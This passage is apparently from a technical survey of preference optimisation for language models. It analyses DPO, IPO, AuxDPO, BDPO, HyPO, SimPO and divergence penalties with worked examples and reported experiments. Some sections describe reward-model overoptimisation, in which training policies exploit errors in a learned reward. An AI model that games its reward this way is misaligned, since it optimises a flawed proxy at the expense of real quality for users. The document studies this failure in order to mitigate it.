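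The general argument is less complete for losses computed on fresh samples. Such a loss satisfies the prevalence condition, so by Proposition 3.3 it is an h-win rate only if it also satisfies the preference condition. It doesn't, because its value for a pair depends on what the policy implies as well as on what people prefer. But an objective that isn't an h-win rate could still rank policies in the same order as one, so each loss needs its own counterexample. Zhang and Ranganath's pair of policies also provides one for IPO with β = 1. The IPO loss is 4.95 for (0.60, 0.07, 0.33) and 8.53 for (0.56, 0.43, 0.01), so it too is lower for the policy that wins less often and is further from the reference.

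### When the model cannot express the reward

So far the policy could take any form. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so changing its probability for one response also changes others. π* may then lie outside the policy class, the set of policies that the model can represent. Statisticians call this misspecification, and Gopalan and colleagues argue that it is the normal situation for DPO.

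In the misspecified case, no parameter setting matches all the true preference probabilities. Minimising the DPO loss gives the best overall fit, which depends on which pairs appear most often. Gopalan and colleagues construct an example in which this makes the policy worse than the reference, even with unlimited data, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model and an optimiser that finds the exact minimum.

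One prompt has three responses, "best", "middle" and "worst", with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3. The model has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities for best, middle and worst are proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Raising θ makes middle more likely and best less likely, and no value of θ makes both more likely than worst.

The implicit reward of middle exceeds that of worst by βθ, and the true difference is 1. If nearly all comparisons are between these two responses, the loss is lowest when βθ is close to 1, so with β = 1, θ is about 1. The policy correctly ranks middle above worst, but it could do so only by making the best response rare.

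| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between middle and worst | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.85 | 0.468 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.481 | 0.205 | 0.314 | 1.17 | 0.534 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.664 | 0.091 | 0.245 | 1.42 | 0.585 |

RLHF adjusts the same single parameter, but it moves θ to about −1. If the reward model is accurate, the resulting policy's expected reward can't be lower than the reference's, because θ can always stay at zero with no penalty.

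The reference gives every response a third of the time, so this failure isn't due to poor coverage, the usual explanation for DPO's failures, in which the reference rarely produces some important response. The failure does require unbalanced data. If the other two kinds of comparison are equally common, DPO moves the wrong way only when comparisons of middle with worst are more than about 3.6 times as common as either, or about 65% of the total. Pairs drawn from this reference would be balanced, and DPO would then improve on it. The example is therefore mainly a warning about datasets that someone else assembled, where the developer can't control which responses are compared.

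IPO would fail in the same way. If a loss compares only the middle and worst responses, and is lowest when the middle one has the higher implicit reward, minimizing it pushes θ up.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset δ to each response's implicit reward. The offsets and the model's parameters are trained together to minimise the DPO loss. The offsets can account for the part of the true reward that the model cannot represent, so fitting that part no longer distorts the parameters.

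Without a restriction, the offsets could explain all the preferences and leave the model with nothing to learn. AuxDPO allows only those offsets that would not change the direction of an RLHF step from the reference:

E[ δ(x, y) · ∇ log ref(y|x) ] = 0, with y drawn from the reference.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which records how the log-probability changes with each parameter.

In the example, θ moves best and middle in opposite directions, so adding the same amount d to the rewards of both has no first-order effect on the θ that RLHF would reach. In AuxDPO, d is a free parameter. With β = 1, the implicit rewards relative to worst become θ + d for middle and −θ + d for best. Matching the true rewards requires θ + d = 1 and −θ + d = 2, which gives d = 1.5 and θ = −0.5. This solution doesn't depend on the proportions of the comparisons, as long as at least two of the three kinds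 appear.

This policy has a win rate of 0.541, which is higher than DPO's with either dataset but lower than RLHF's 0.585. The gap arises because AuxDPO's guarantee is local. Gopalan and colleagues prove that its optimum approaches the RLHF optimum when β is large enough to keep both close to the reference. With β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050 and RLHF gives −0.053.

The version of AuxDPO for large models has weaker support. It gives each training pair two offsets, one for the winner and one for the loser, and replaces the exact restriction with a penalty calculated on each batch. A large model has many more parameters than the batch has offsets, so unless the gradients of the different responses are linearly dependent, the only offsets that satisfy the restriction exactly on that batch are all zero. Zero offsets turn AuxDPO back into DPO. Gopalan and colleagues add a term to keep the offsets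 away from what they call "the trivial solution", so the method they run on large models relies on violating the restriction slightly, which their proof doesn't cover.

AuxDPO was tested on three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, against DPO, IPO and a DPO variant called DPOP. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and then answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as law and chemistry. The model answered 25.4% correctly before this training, 27.1% after training with DPO and 39.3% after training with AuxDPO. When trained on MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also did best in nearly all the tests of whether a model scores the preferred response above the rejected one, though IPO beat it in one.

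The researchers also report that AuxDPO's advantage is large when they train only the last block of the network or a small adapter. That fits their explanation, since a model with fewer adjustable parameters can represent fewer reward functions. But none of these measurements is a win rate against the reference, and the offsets may help for other reasons, such as reducing the influence of mislabelled pairs.

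### What surrogate-loss theory offers in reply

A defender of DPO can accept all these counterexamples and answer that they involve policies far from the optimum. Machine learning often trains on a surrogate, a smooth loss used in place of a quantity that is hard to optimise directly. Theorists ask that the surrogate be calibrated, meaning that a model whose surrogate loss is close enough to the minimum must also be close to the best on the quantity of interest. They don't expect it to rank every pair of models correctly.

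DPO has a guarantee of this type under favourable conditions. By Pinsker's inequality, if the loss is ε above its minimum, the mean squared error in the implied preference probabilities is at most ε/2. An excess of 0.0002 therefore means a root-mean-square error of at most 0.01. If the log density ratios are also bounded, accurate probabilities imply accurate reward differences.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, supplies the last step, from rewards to policies. He compares the learned policy with the policy that has the highest expected reward within a divergence limit. He proves that, once the learned policy is rescaled to that limit, the distance between the two is at most a constant times the error in the learned policy's implicit reward. Policies that are close together also have similar win rates.

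The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the target, which Gopalan and colleagues deny. It also assumes that the data cover every response the reference can produce, and that each of these responses has at least some fixed minimum probability under the reference. The constant depends on such bounds, and for a language model that minimum is extremely small. In the one-in-a-million example, for instance, the policy's loss was within 0.0001 of the minimum, but its win rate was 0.24, compared with 0.63 for the RLHF optimum.

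Kallus's main concern is a different assumption, the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model. He allows any increasing curve, which he calls the link, and DPO is the special case in which the link is known to be logistic. One of his methods does not use the link. It defines s as the winner's log density ratio minus the loser's, and looks for the policy that makes s_i + s_j positive for the most pairs of recorded comparisons, i and j.

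Gradient methods can't optimise a count of passes directly, so Kallus replaces the count with the logistic surrogate log(1 + e^(−s_i − s_j)). He calls the result pairs-of-pairs DPO because ordinary DPO with β = 1 uses log(1 + e^(−s_i)).

Kallus combines earlier results on surrogate losses with his own theorem and finds that if the surrogate loss is ε above its minimum, the share of passes can fall short of the best possible by an amount of order √ε, and the error in the implicit reward can be of order ε^(1/4). To halve the bound on the reward error, training must reduce the excess loss by a factor of 16. He describes this as a conservative worst case that improves when preferences are less noisy.

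Calibration limits how bad a policy can be when its loss is nearly minimal, but developers routinely need to compare two half-trained policies, and it doesn't show which is better. In the running example, with all pairs drawn from the reference and β = 1, the lowest possible loss is 0.613 because the judge's choices are partly random. The untrained reference has a loss of 0.693, only 0.08 higher, so a loss can look close to the minimum before training has improved the policy at all.

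Kallus tested his methods in a simulation with ten possible responses and 1,000 preference pairs, repeated 1,000 times. With a logistic link, DPO and the alternatives all performed well. As he moved the link away from the logistic curve, DPO's expected reward at a fixed divergence fell. Small changes had little effect on pairs-of-pairs DPO, but larger ones lowered its reward too. A method that estimates the link during training did best throughout. He found a similar pattern in a small experiment with the language model Qwen3-0.6B, which used a reward model's scores as the true reward, except that pairs-of-pairs DPO was the most stable of the new methods.

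## Does a lower DPO loss move the policy away from its reference?

A policy with a lower DPO loss than the reference must differ from it, but the loss doesn't determine how far the policy has moved. The reference's loss is log 2, or about 0.693, for every β, because all its implicit rewards are zero.

Lowering the loss does require the policy to move on the training pairs. By the tangent bound from the previous section, lowering it by Δ requires the preferred response's log density ratio to exceed the rejected one's by at least 2Δ/β on average. With β = 0.1, lowering the loss by 0.1 requires an average gap of at least 2, or a factor of about 7.4 between the density ratios. But if both responses in a pair are very rare under the policy, the gap between their log density ratios can change a lot with almost no effect on the divergence.

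### Distance at a fixed loss

Suppose again that the data compare only *a* and *b*, and that β = 1. Every policy under which *a* is 1.8 times as likely as *b* reaches the minimum loss of 0.325.

| Policy (a, b, c) | DPO loss | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.100, 0.500, 0.400) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0 |
| (0.044, 0.056, 0.900) | 0.362 | 0.433 | 0.572 |
| (0.296, 0.164, 0.540) | 0.325 | 0.560 | 0.300 |
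| (0.643, 0.357, 0) | 0.325 | 0.739 | 1.076 |

Of the policies that reach the minimum, the last two are the nearest to the reference and the farthest from it. The loss can also fall while the policy moves back towards the reference. For example, going from (0.044, 0.056, 0.900) to (0.296, 0.164, 0.540) lowers the loss and nearly halves the divergence.

A larger β brings the nearest of these policies closer to the reference but barely limits how far the others can be from it. With β = 10, the nearest has a divergence of 0.002, but a policy that almost always answers c can still reach the minimum loss with a divergence of nearly 0.92. That value is log(1/0.4), because the reference answers c 40% of the time. If the reference answered c one time in a million, the divergence would be nearly 13.8.

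The model and the optimiser determine which of these policies training reaches. Suppose the model has a separate adjustable score for each response, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Small gradient steps from the reference then raise a's score, lower b's by the same amount, and leave c's unchanged. With β = 1, training ends at (0.346, 0.192, 0.462). The divergence there is 0.312, close to the smallest possible among these policies. The probability of c rises from 0.40 to 0.46, although no comparison includes c.

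### Why both probabilities can fall

In language models, DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, explain why the loss permits this. If the target for a pair is an implied probability of 1 − ε that the preferred response wins, the loss is lowest when

π(y_w) = η · π(y_l), with η = ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β) · ref(y_w)/ref(y_l).

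This is one equation with two unknown probabilities. If β = 1, ε = 1/11 and the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the preferred response and 0.01 for the rejected one, then η = 20. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy the equation, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. Both responses are more likely than under the reference with the first pair, and less likely with the second. (The second pair in the original example has a ratio of 5 instead of 20, apparently by mistake.) The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but both can fall arbitrarily close to zero during training.

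The equation doesn't explain why training tends to go downwards. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, answer this by following very small gradient steps on one pair. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters, and let d_w and d_l be the weights that the loss puts on them. Then

rate of change of log π(y_w) = d_w · |g_w|² − d_l · (g_w · g_l),

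rate of change of log π(y_l) = d_w · (g_w · g_l) − d_l · |g_l|².

In fine-tuning, the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities, g_w and g_l, usually point in similar directions, so a step that lowers the rejected response's log-probability also tends to lower the preferred one's. In DPO and IPO, the weights on these gradients, d_w and d_l, are always equal. Suppose both weights are 1, g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The preferred response's log-probability then changes at a rate of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the rejected one's at 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. The gap between the log-probabilities grows, so the loss falls even though both responses become less likely.

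Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, blame the logarithm in the loss instead. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains the factor 1/π(y_l), which grows without limit as that probability shrinks. When β is below 1, as it usually is, this factor grows faster than the loss's weight on a correctly ranked pair shrinks. But training changes probabilities only by updating parameters, and DPO weights both responses equally in terms of log-probabilities, so Chen and colleagues' equations describe a training step more directly.

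A fall in both probabilities isn't necessarily harmful, because the lost probability may go to better responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. The data compare only the first two, but the model treats the second as halfway between the first and third. If the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, a model fitted to the comparisons can learn that the third response is best. (The printed example has the rewards in the opposite order, which would make the first response best.) With β = 1, the third response's probability rises from 0.333 to 0.989, while the second, preferred in most comparisons, falls to 0.011.

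Song and colleagues simulated both possibilities. In one simulation, 100 responses had 16 shared features, and 10,000 comparisons covered only the first 50 responses. DPO made the preferred responses less likely and the best response more likely, even though the best response never appeared in the data. In the other, 500 responses shared no features, and the data covered half of them. DPO again moved probability to unseen responses, but it had no information about which of them were good.

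### Remedies for falling probabilities

The DPO loss alone does not determine how far the policy moves from its reference, so Asadi and colleagues add a second equation that does. One version keeps the sum of the two responses' log-probabilities at its reference value, and another does the same for the sum of their probabilities. Under either version, if one response becomes more likely, the other must become less likely. When the data compare only a and b, the log-probability version gives the policy (0.300, 0.167, 0.533), with a divergence of 0.300, and the probability version gives (0.386, 0.214, 0.400), with a divergence of 0.339.

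The two equations can't be strict requirements if one prompt has several comparisons. If responses a, b and c are all compared with each other, only the reference policy satisfies either equation for every pair. Asadi and colleagues use a small penalty for breaking the equation, so the policy can still move away from the reference.

Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback with two versions of their remedy and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the resulting models' answers with DPO's on 200 held-out prompts. The log version did better than the other. It also beat DPO and three earlier remedies on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 scores, and beat DPO again on a 13-billion-parameter model. On Reddit summaries, the gains appeared when the models sampled their answers more randomly. But they also observed that the best models had usually raised the probability of some unseen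 answers, and that making preferred answers more likely didn't always help.

Cho and colleagues' method, BDPO, replaces π(y_l) in the DPO loss with a mixture, λ · π(y_l) + (1 − λ) · ref(y_l). The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ) · ref(y_l), so driving the rejected response to zero brings only a limited gain. For a single pair, any policy whose BDPO loss is no higher than the reference's must satisfy

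π(y_w) / mixture(y_l) ≥ ref(y_w) / ref(y_l),

and therefore π(y_w) ≥ (1 − λ) · ref(y_w). With λ = 0.5, the preferred response keeps at least half its original probability. The guarantee doesn't extend to every pair in a large dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises. Nor does it limit the distance from the reference. With one pair, the BDPO loss is lowest when the policy always gives the preferred response, whatever β is.

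Cho and colleagues compared BDPO with two other remedies. DPOP adds a penalty when the preferred response's probability falls below its reference value, and DPO+NLL adds the fine-tuning loss on preferred responses. They trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses, while all three remedies raised the probability of the preferred response. But DPO+NLL, like DPO, moved the policy far from the reference, while BDPO and DPOP kept it close. With typical settings of β = 0.1 and a weight of 1 on the fine-tuning loss, the fine-tuning loss in DPO+NLL pushes up the preferred response's probability at least ten times as hard as the DPO loss does.

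| Test | DPO | DPOP | DPO+NLL | BDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval), 0.5B model | 25.25 | 26.46 | 25.95 | 27.15 |
| Following instructions (IFEval), 7B model | 72.73 | 72.46 | 73.53 | 74.28 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), 0.5B model | 27.45 | 29.04 | 26.91 | 29.95 |

BDPO scored highest on all three tests, but Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score of 25% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, as large as BDPO's lead over DPO on the smaller model.

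Chen and colleagues' method, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients during training without changing the loss. By their equations, the probability of the rejected response falls and that of the preferred response doesn't if d_l/d_w lies between ρ|g_w|/|g_l| and |g_w|/(ρ|g_l|), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. In the example above, the range is 0.4 to 0.625, which excludes DPO's constant ratio of 1. They report that calibration often produced the intended changes in probability across different losses and model sizes, and improved later test results in several settings. They don't claim that preserving the preferred response is always best.

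### When the labels always agree

Azar and colleagues identify a different reason why DPO can move too far. If everyone prefers y to z, the loss on that pair is −log σ(t), where t is the implicit reward of y minus that of z. The loss keeps falling as t grows, so it has no minimum at any finite t. Training can always lower the loss by making z less likely, and in the limit z has probability zero for every value of β.

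Labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y, three independent labels will all favour y about half the time. With one label per pair, as is common, the recorded preference is always unanimous. If a response appears only as a loser, training can then keep reducing the DPO loss by lowering that response's probability, however good the response is.

At a given loss, a larger β means a smaller log density ratio gap. Reaching a loss of 0.01 on a pair requires a gap of 4.6 with β = 1 and 46 with β = 0.1. β therefore restrains the policy somewhat if the developer stops training early, but the restraint does not last if training continues.

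Azar and colleagues tested this with three responses and one recorded comparison for each pair, all consistent with the order a, b, c. The policy trained with DPO always gave a, at every β they tried. They argue that RLHF is less prone to this because developers regularise the reward model. This keeps the rewards finite even when the labels alone would make them infinite, so the KL penalty still has an effect.

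### IPO's finite target

IPO's squared loss is lowest for each pair when the gap between the two log density ratios equals 1/(2β), and it rises again if the gap exceeds that value. If the reference gives two responses equally often and the preference between them is unanimous, IPO's optimal policy gives the preferred one with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.993 for β = 0.1, 0.622 for β = 1 and 0.512 for β = 10. The policy's divergence from the reference is 0.65, 0.03 and 0.0003 respectively, while DPO's optimum has a divergence of log 2, or 0.693, in all three cases.

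Asadi and colleagues point out that a finite target doesn't require a squared loss. DPO also has a finite target if the developer replaces each label of 1 with 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the target gap is 2.197/β.

Neither change controls responses outside the data. If the data compare only a and b, people prefer a to b 90% of the time, and β = 1, the IPO loss is lowest when the gap between the log density ratios is 0.4. The policy nearest to the reference with that gap has a divergence of only 0.008. But a policy that almost always answers c can have the same gap at a divergence of nearly 0.92, as can happen with DPO. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single optimum if the data and the reference cover the same responses, but infinitely many if the data leave out a response that the reference gives.

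### Data coverage and bounded divergence

Song and colleagues ask what the data must cover for a low loss to guarantee a good policy, assuming that the reference generates the compared responses. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires every possible policy's density ratio (its probability of a response divided by the reference's) to be at most a fixed constant C on every response. A policy that always gives response y has a density ratio of 1/ref(y) on y, so C must be at least 1/ref(y) for the reference's rarest response.

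Without global coverage, a small error in the implicit reward can make the policy's divergence from the reference infinite. Suppose some response has zero probability under the reference, and the DPO policy's implicit rewards for all the others are 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, those other responses have a total probability of e^(−0.1), or 0.905. The remaining 0.095 can go to the response with zero probability under the reference, which makes the divergence infinite. The DPO loss is still at its minimum, because the error is the same for every response in the data and cancels from each comparison. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

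An ordinary language model gives every string some probability, so the divergence is finite in practice, but it can be large. If the reference gave the missing response a probability of 10^(−20), that response alone would add about 4.2 to the divergence.

RLHF has a guarantee here because it calculates its KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If the learned reward always lies between −R and R, the optimal policy can gain at most 2R in expected reward over the reference. The penalty can't exceed that gain, so

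KL(π_RLHF ‖ ref) ≤ 2R/β.

With R = 5 and β = 0.1, the limit is 100, which is loose. DPO has no equivalent limit because its implicit reward has no fixed range.

Song and colleagues prove that, under global coverage, DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most proportional to C times the root-mean-square reward error. For RLHF, C only has to limit the density ratios of policies whose divergence is within 2R/β. That limit always exists, but it can be very large. For example, a policy with a divergence of 1 that gives some response 10% of the time could have a density ratio on the order of e^10, or about 22,000, on that response. Such large ratios are one reason to consider chi-squared penalties.

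They also propose a remedy, HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss. During training the model generates new responses, and the program uses them to estimate the penalty. It needs no labels for these responses and no reward model. Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries, with three runs for each configuration and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
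|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO while staying closer to the reference, so at least some of DPO's extra movement did not improve its win rate. On a Llama 3 chat model, HyPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the original model. HyPO's MT-Bench score was 8.09, almost the same as the original model's 8.10, while DPO's fell to 7.75. HyPO still had lower win rates on summaries than full reinforcement learning, and Song and colleagues say their coverage theory may not fully explain this gap.

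### When the reference prefers the wrong response

Staying close to the reference is less desirable on preference pairs where the reference favours the rejected response. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls such pairs pessimistic. DPO measures improvement over the reference, so its training signal can fade before the policy ranks the pair correctly.

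Suppose the preferred response's log-probability is 3 below the rejected one's under the reference and 1 below it under the policy. With β = 1, the implicit reward gap is 2, so DPO gives the pair a gradient weight of σ(−2), or 0.119. A loss that ignored the reference would give it σ(1), or 0.731. Yuan and colleagues use the term "premature satisfaction" for this drop in weight while the policy still favors the rejected response. A better reference reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even a Llama 3 reference that had already been preference-trained favored the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

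Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, treats the reference as neutral on pessimistic pairs and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. (They also call it HyPO, but it is unrelated to Song and colleagues' method of the same abbreviation.) They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on instruction-following tests.

Under a KL-penalised objective, though, DPO's signal fades where it should. The RLHF optimum balances reward against distance from the reference, so with a strong penalty it can still favour the worse response. In the running example, people prefer a, but the reference gives b five times as often. The optimum for β = 2 still gives b more often, with probability 0.444 against 0.266 for a. Hybrid-DPO changes this balance. With β = 1 and comparisons between only a and b, its loss is lowest when a is about 8.2 times as likely as b, compared with 1.8 times for DPO. The smallest divergence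 from the reference needed to minimise the loss is 0.57 for Hybrid-DPO and 0.30 for DPO. Hybrid-DPO's higher test scores may therefore come partly from moving further from the reference.

### Training without a reference

SimPO, another direct method, drops the reference altogether. It divides each response's log-probability by its length and trains the preferred response's score to exceed the rejected one's by a fixed margin. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, connect it to an objective that rewards randomness:

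E[r] + α · H(π),

where H is the entropy, the average of −log π over the policy's responses. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/α). Repeating the DPO derivation with this policy gives a loss like DPO's but without the reference probabilities. SimPO's length adjustment and margin don't follow from the derivation, and Çağatan and Akgün describe them as practical additions.

Rewarding entropy is equivalent to penalising divergence from a uniform distribution over all responses. In the running example with α = 1, the optimal policy is (0.844, 0.094, 0.063). It wins 80.8% of comparisons with the original reference, but diverges from it by 1.53. The RLHF optimum at β = 1 wins 68.6% and diverges by 0.611. A language model's possible responses include a vast number of meaningless strings, and a uniform distribution gives each as much weight as a good answer. Only the reward discourages these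 strings, and reward models are unreliable on unfamiliar text.

Çağatan and Akgün tested the entropy objective with reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. At a learning rate of 10^(−6), all three models began to exploit the reward model, regardless of the entropy weight. Training with a KL penalty stayed stable at the same learning rate.

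Reducing the learning rate to 10^(−7) stabilised the smallest and largest models. The smallest then beat its starting model, but it did about equally well without the entropy term, so that term didn't cause the improvement. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its starting model with any entropy weight, even at half that learning rate. Entropy tended to rise in the runs that went wrong and fall in the stable ones.

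These were single runs, so chance may explain why the middle-sized model did worst. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO avoids the same failure because it trains on a fixed dataset and has a target margin. A policy trained by reinforcement learning keeps generating new responses, so it can keep finding new errors in the reward model.

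## What changes under other divergences, and when the preference model is wrong?

Developers can measure distance from the reference policy with divergences other than KL. Under Bradley-Terry, the optimal policy still wins at least half its comparisons with the reference for a wide family of these divergences. The choice of divergence matters more when the rewards come from a learned model with errors, because some divergences barely penalize a policy for making a rare response common.

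### A family of penalties

An f-divergence applies a convex function f to the density ratio w(y) = π(y|x)/ref(y|x) and averages the result over the reference's responses:

D_f(π ‖ ref) = E[ f(w(y)) ], with y drawn from the reference and f(1) = 0.

If f(w) = w log w, this is the KL divergence used so far, which specialists call reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the two policies, and its function is f(w) = −log w. The chi-squared divergence uses half the squared deviation of the ratio from 1, f(w) = ½(w − 1)². (Some authors leave out the ½, which doubles the penalty for a given β.)

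Objectives with any of these penalties have regularised correspondence, because the earlier proof only rearranged an inequality and never used the formula for KL. For the same reason, no policy at least as close to the reference as the optimum can have a higher h-win rate, if distance is measured with the same divergence as the penalty.

To find the optimum, suppose that training moves a little probability from response z to response y. The average score changes in proportion to s(y) − s(z), and the penalty changes in proportion to β · [f′(w(y)) − f′(w(z))], where f′ is the slope of f. At the optimum no such move can help, so s − βf′(w) must have the same value, λ, for every response that the policy gives. If f is smooth and strictly convex, its slope always increases, so we can invert it:

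w(y) = (f′)^(−1)( (s(y) − λ) / β ).

λ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For some penalties, the formula would give a low-scoring response a negative probability, so the optimal policy never produces that response. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states the formula for penalties whose f′ is undefined at zero and which therefore never need this cut-off. These include both kinds of KL but not chi-squared.

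With or without the cut-off, a response with a higher score never has a lower density ratio. The covariance proof for the KL optimum used only this property and the fact that calibrated reward rises with reward. Under Bradley-Terry, the optimum's win rate is therefore at least 0.5 for every smooth, strictly convex f, and above 0.5 on any prompt where the reference's responses differ in reward.

### Reverse KL, forward KL and chi-squared

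The three penalties differ in how fast the density ratio rises with the score:

- Reverse KL: w = exp(s/β) / Z, which rises exponentially.
- Forward KL: w = β / (λ − s), where λ is above the highest score. The ratio grows without limit as s approaches λ.
- Chi-squared: w = 1 + (s − λ)/β, or zero if this is negative, which rises in a straight line.

In the running example, the reference's mean reward is 0.463. With the chi-squared penalty and β = 1, λ equals this mean, so the density ratio for a is 1 + 2.603 − 0.463 = 3.14, and the ratios for b and c are 0.94 and 0.54. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives the policy (0.314, 0.471, 0.215), which has a win rate of 0.597.

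As long as every response has nonzero probability, the win rate exceeds 0.5 by 0.097/β, where 0.097 is the covariance of reward with calibrated reward. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 doubles this gain and raises the win rate to 0.694. Below β = 0.463, the policy gives c zero probability. At β = 0.25, the response probabilities are (0.899, 0.101, 0) and the win rate is 0.835.

The same β means different things under different penalties, so it is fairer to compare policies with equal win rates. Here β is set separately for each penalty to give a win rate of 0.686:

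| Penalty | β | Optimal policy (a, b, c) | Density ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.52 | (0.511, 0.445, 0.044) | 5.11, 0.89, 0.11 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | (0.540, 0.300, 0.160) | 5.40, 0.60, 0.40 |
| Forward KL | 1.31 | (0.546, 0.269, 0.185) | 5.46, 0.54, 0.46 |

Chi-squared penalizes the large ratio on a most heavily, so its optimum puts less probability on a and makes up the difference by nearly eliminating c. The forward KL penalty grows without limit as a ratio approaches zero, so its optimum keeps more of c. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer forward KL if they want to preserve the variety of the reference's answers, and chi-squared if they worry about rare responses becoming common.

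### Fine-tuning as a chi-squared penalty

Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses has no explicit penalty, but its target is the optimum of a penalised objective. Take the ordinary win rate minus a chi-squared penalty, so that the score is the calibrated reward C. Its mean under the reference is 0.5, so the optimal density ratio is

w = 1 + (C − 0.5)/β.

At β = ½ this is 1 + 2C − 1 = 2C, which is the density ratio of the fine-tuning target. It is never negative, so the cut-off has no effect.

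The fine-tuning target therefore has the highest win rate of any policy that is no farther from the reference policy in chi-squared distance. Its win rate in the running example is only 0.535 because fine-tuning on winners in effect sets a fairly heavy penalty, which the developer can't adjust.

The two objectives share an optimum but rank other policies differently. On the chi-squared objective, a policy's shortfall is β/2 times the average of (w − w\*)² over the reference's responses, where w is the policy's ratio and w\* is the optimal ratio. If the cut-off applies, the shortfall is at least this large. On the fine-tuning loss, the shortfall is the KL divergence of the policy from the target, averaged over the target's responses. This is very large if the policy almost never gives a response that the target gives often.

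In the earlier example, fine-tuning loss ranked the policy (0.050, 0.050, 0.900) above (0.300, 0.699, 0.001), although the second wins more often and is closer to the reference in KL. The chi-squared objective at β = ½ reverses this ranking, scoring the first policy 0.171 and the second 0.392.

A small shortfall on the chi-squared objective also keeps the win rate close to the optimum's. The difference in win rate is the covariance of w − w\* with C, and the variance of C is at most 1/12, since the mean of C² is at most 1/3. It follows that

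| W(π) − W(π\*) | ≤ √( shortfall / (6β) ).

For β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.02, the win rates differ by at most 0.058, compared with at most 0.1 under a KL penalty.

### Why KL tolerates rare responses

So far we have assumed that the rewards are correct. In practice, developers train on a learned reward, which is most reliable for the kinds of response that the reference policy often gives. Training can then raise the learned reward while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

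How much a penalty helps depends on how sharply it grows when the policy favors responses that the reference rarely gives. Suppose the reference gives some response one time in a million, and training raises that to one time in ten while scaling down the probabilities of all other responses proportionally. The density ratio for that response is 100,000. Forward KL rises to 0.105, reverse KL to 1.06 and chi-squared to about 5,000.

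Reverse KL penalizes large ratios lightly because it averages the logarithm of the ratio, and the natural logarithm of 100,000 is only 11.5. Chi-squared averages the ratio itself, apart from constants.

Suppose the rare response has a true reward of −5 but a learned reward of +5, and every other response has a reward of 0 on both scales. As in the earlier one-in-a-million example, the data would probably not include this response, so the mistake would go unnoticed. With β = 0.1, the reverse KL optimum multiplies the response's relative probability by e^50, so the policy produces it almost every time. This policy scores 3.6 on the learned objective, compared with 0 for the reference, but wins only 0.7% of its comparisons against the reference under the true rewards.

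With a chi-squared penalty and the same β, the optimal policy has a density ratio of 51 on the rare response, so it produces that response about once in 20,000 answers, and its win rate is 0.49998.

The same protection holds in general. Let e be the learned reward minus the true reward, with standard deviation ε over the reference's responses. The learned gain over the reference exceeds the true gain by the covariance of w with e. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of w is √(2χ²), where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence. The learned gain therefore overstates the true gain by at most ε · √(2χ²).

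If a policy scores above the reference on the learned objective, its learned gain is more than βχ², so

true gain > βχ² − ε · √(2χ²) ≥ −ε²/(2β).

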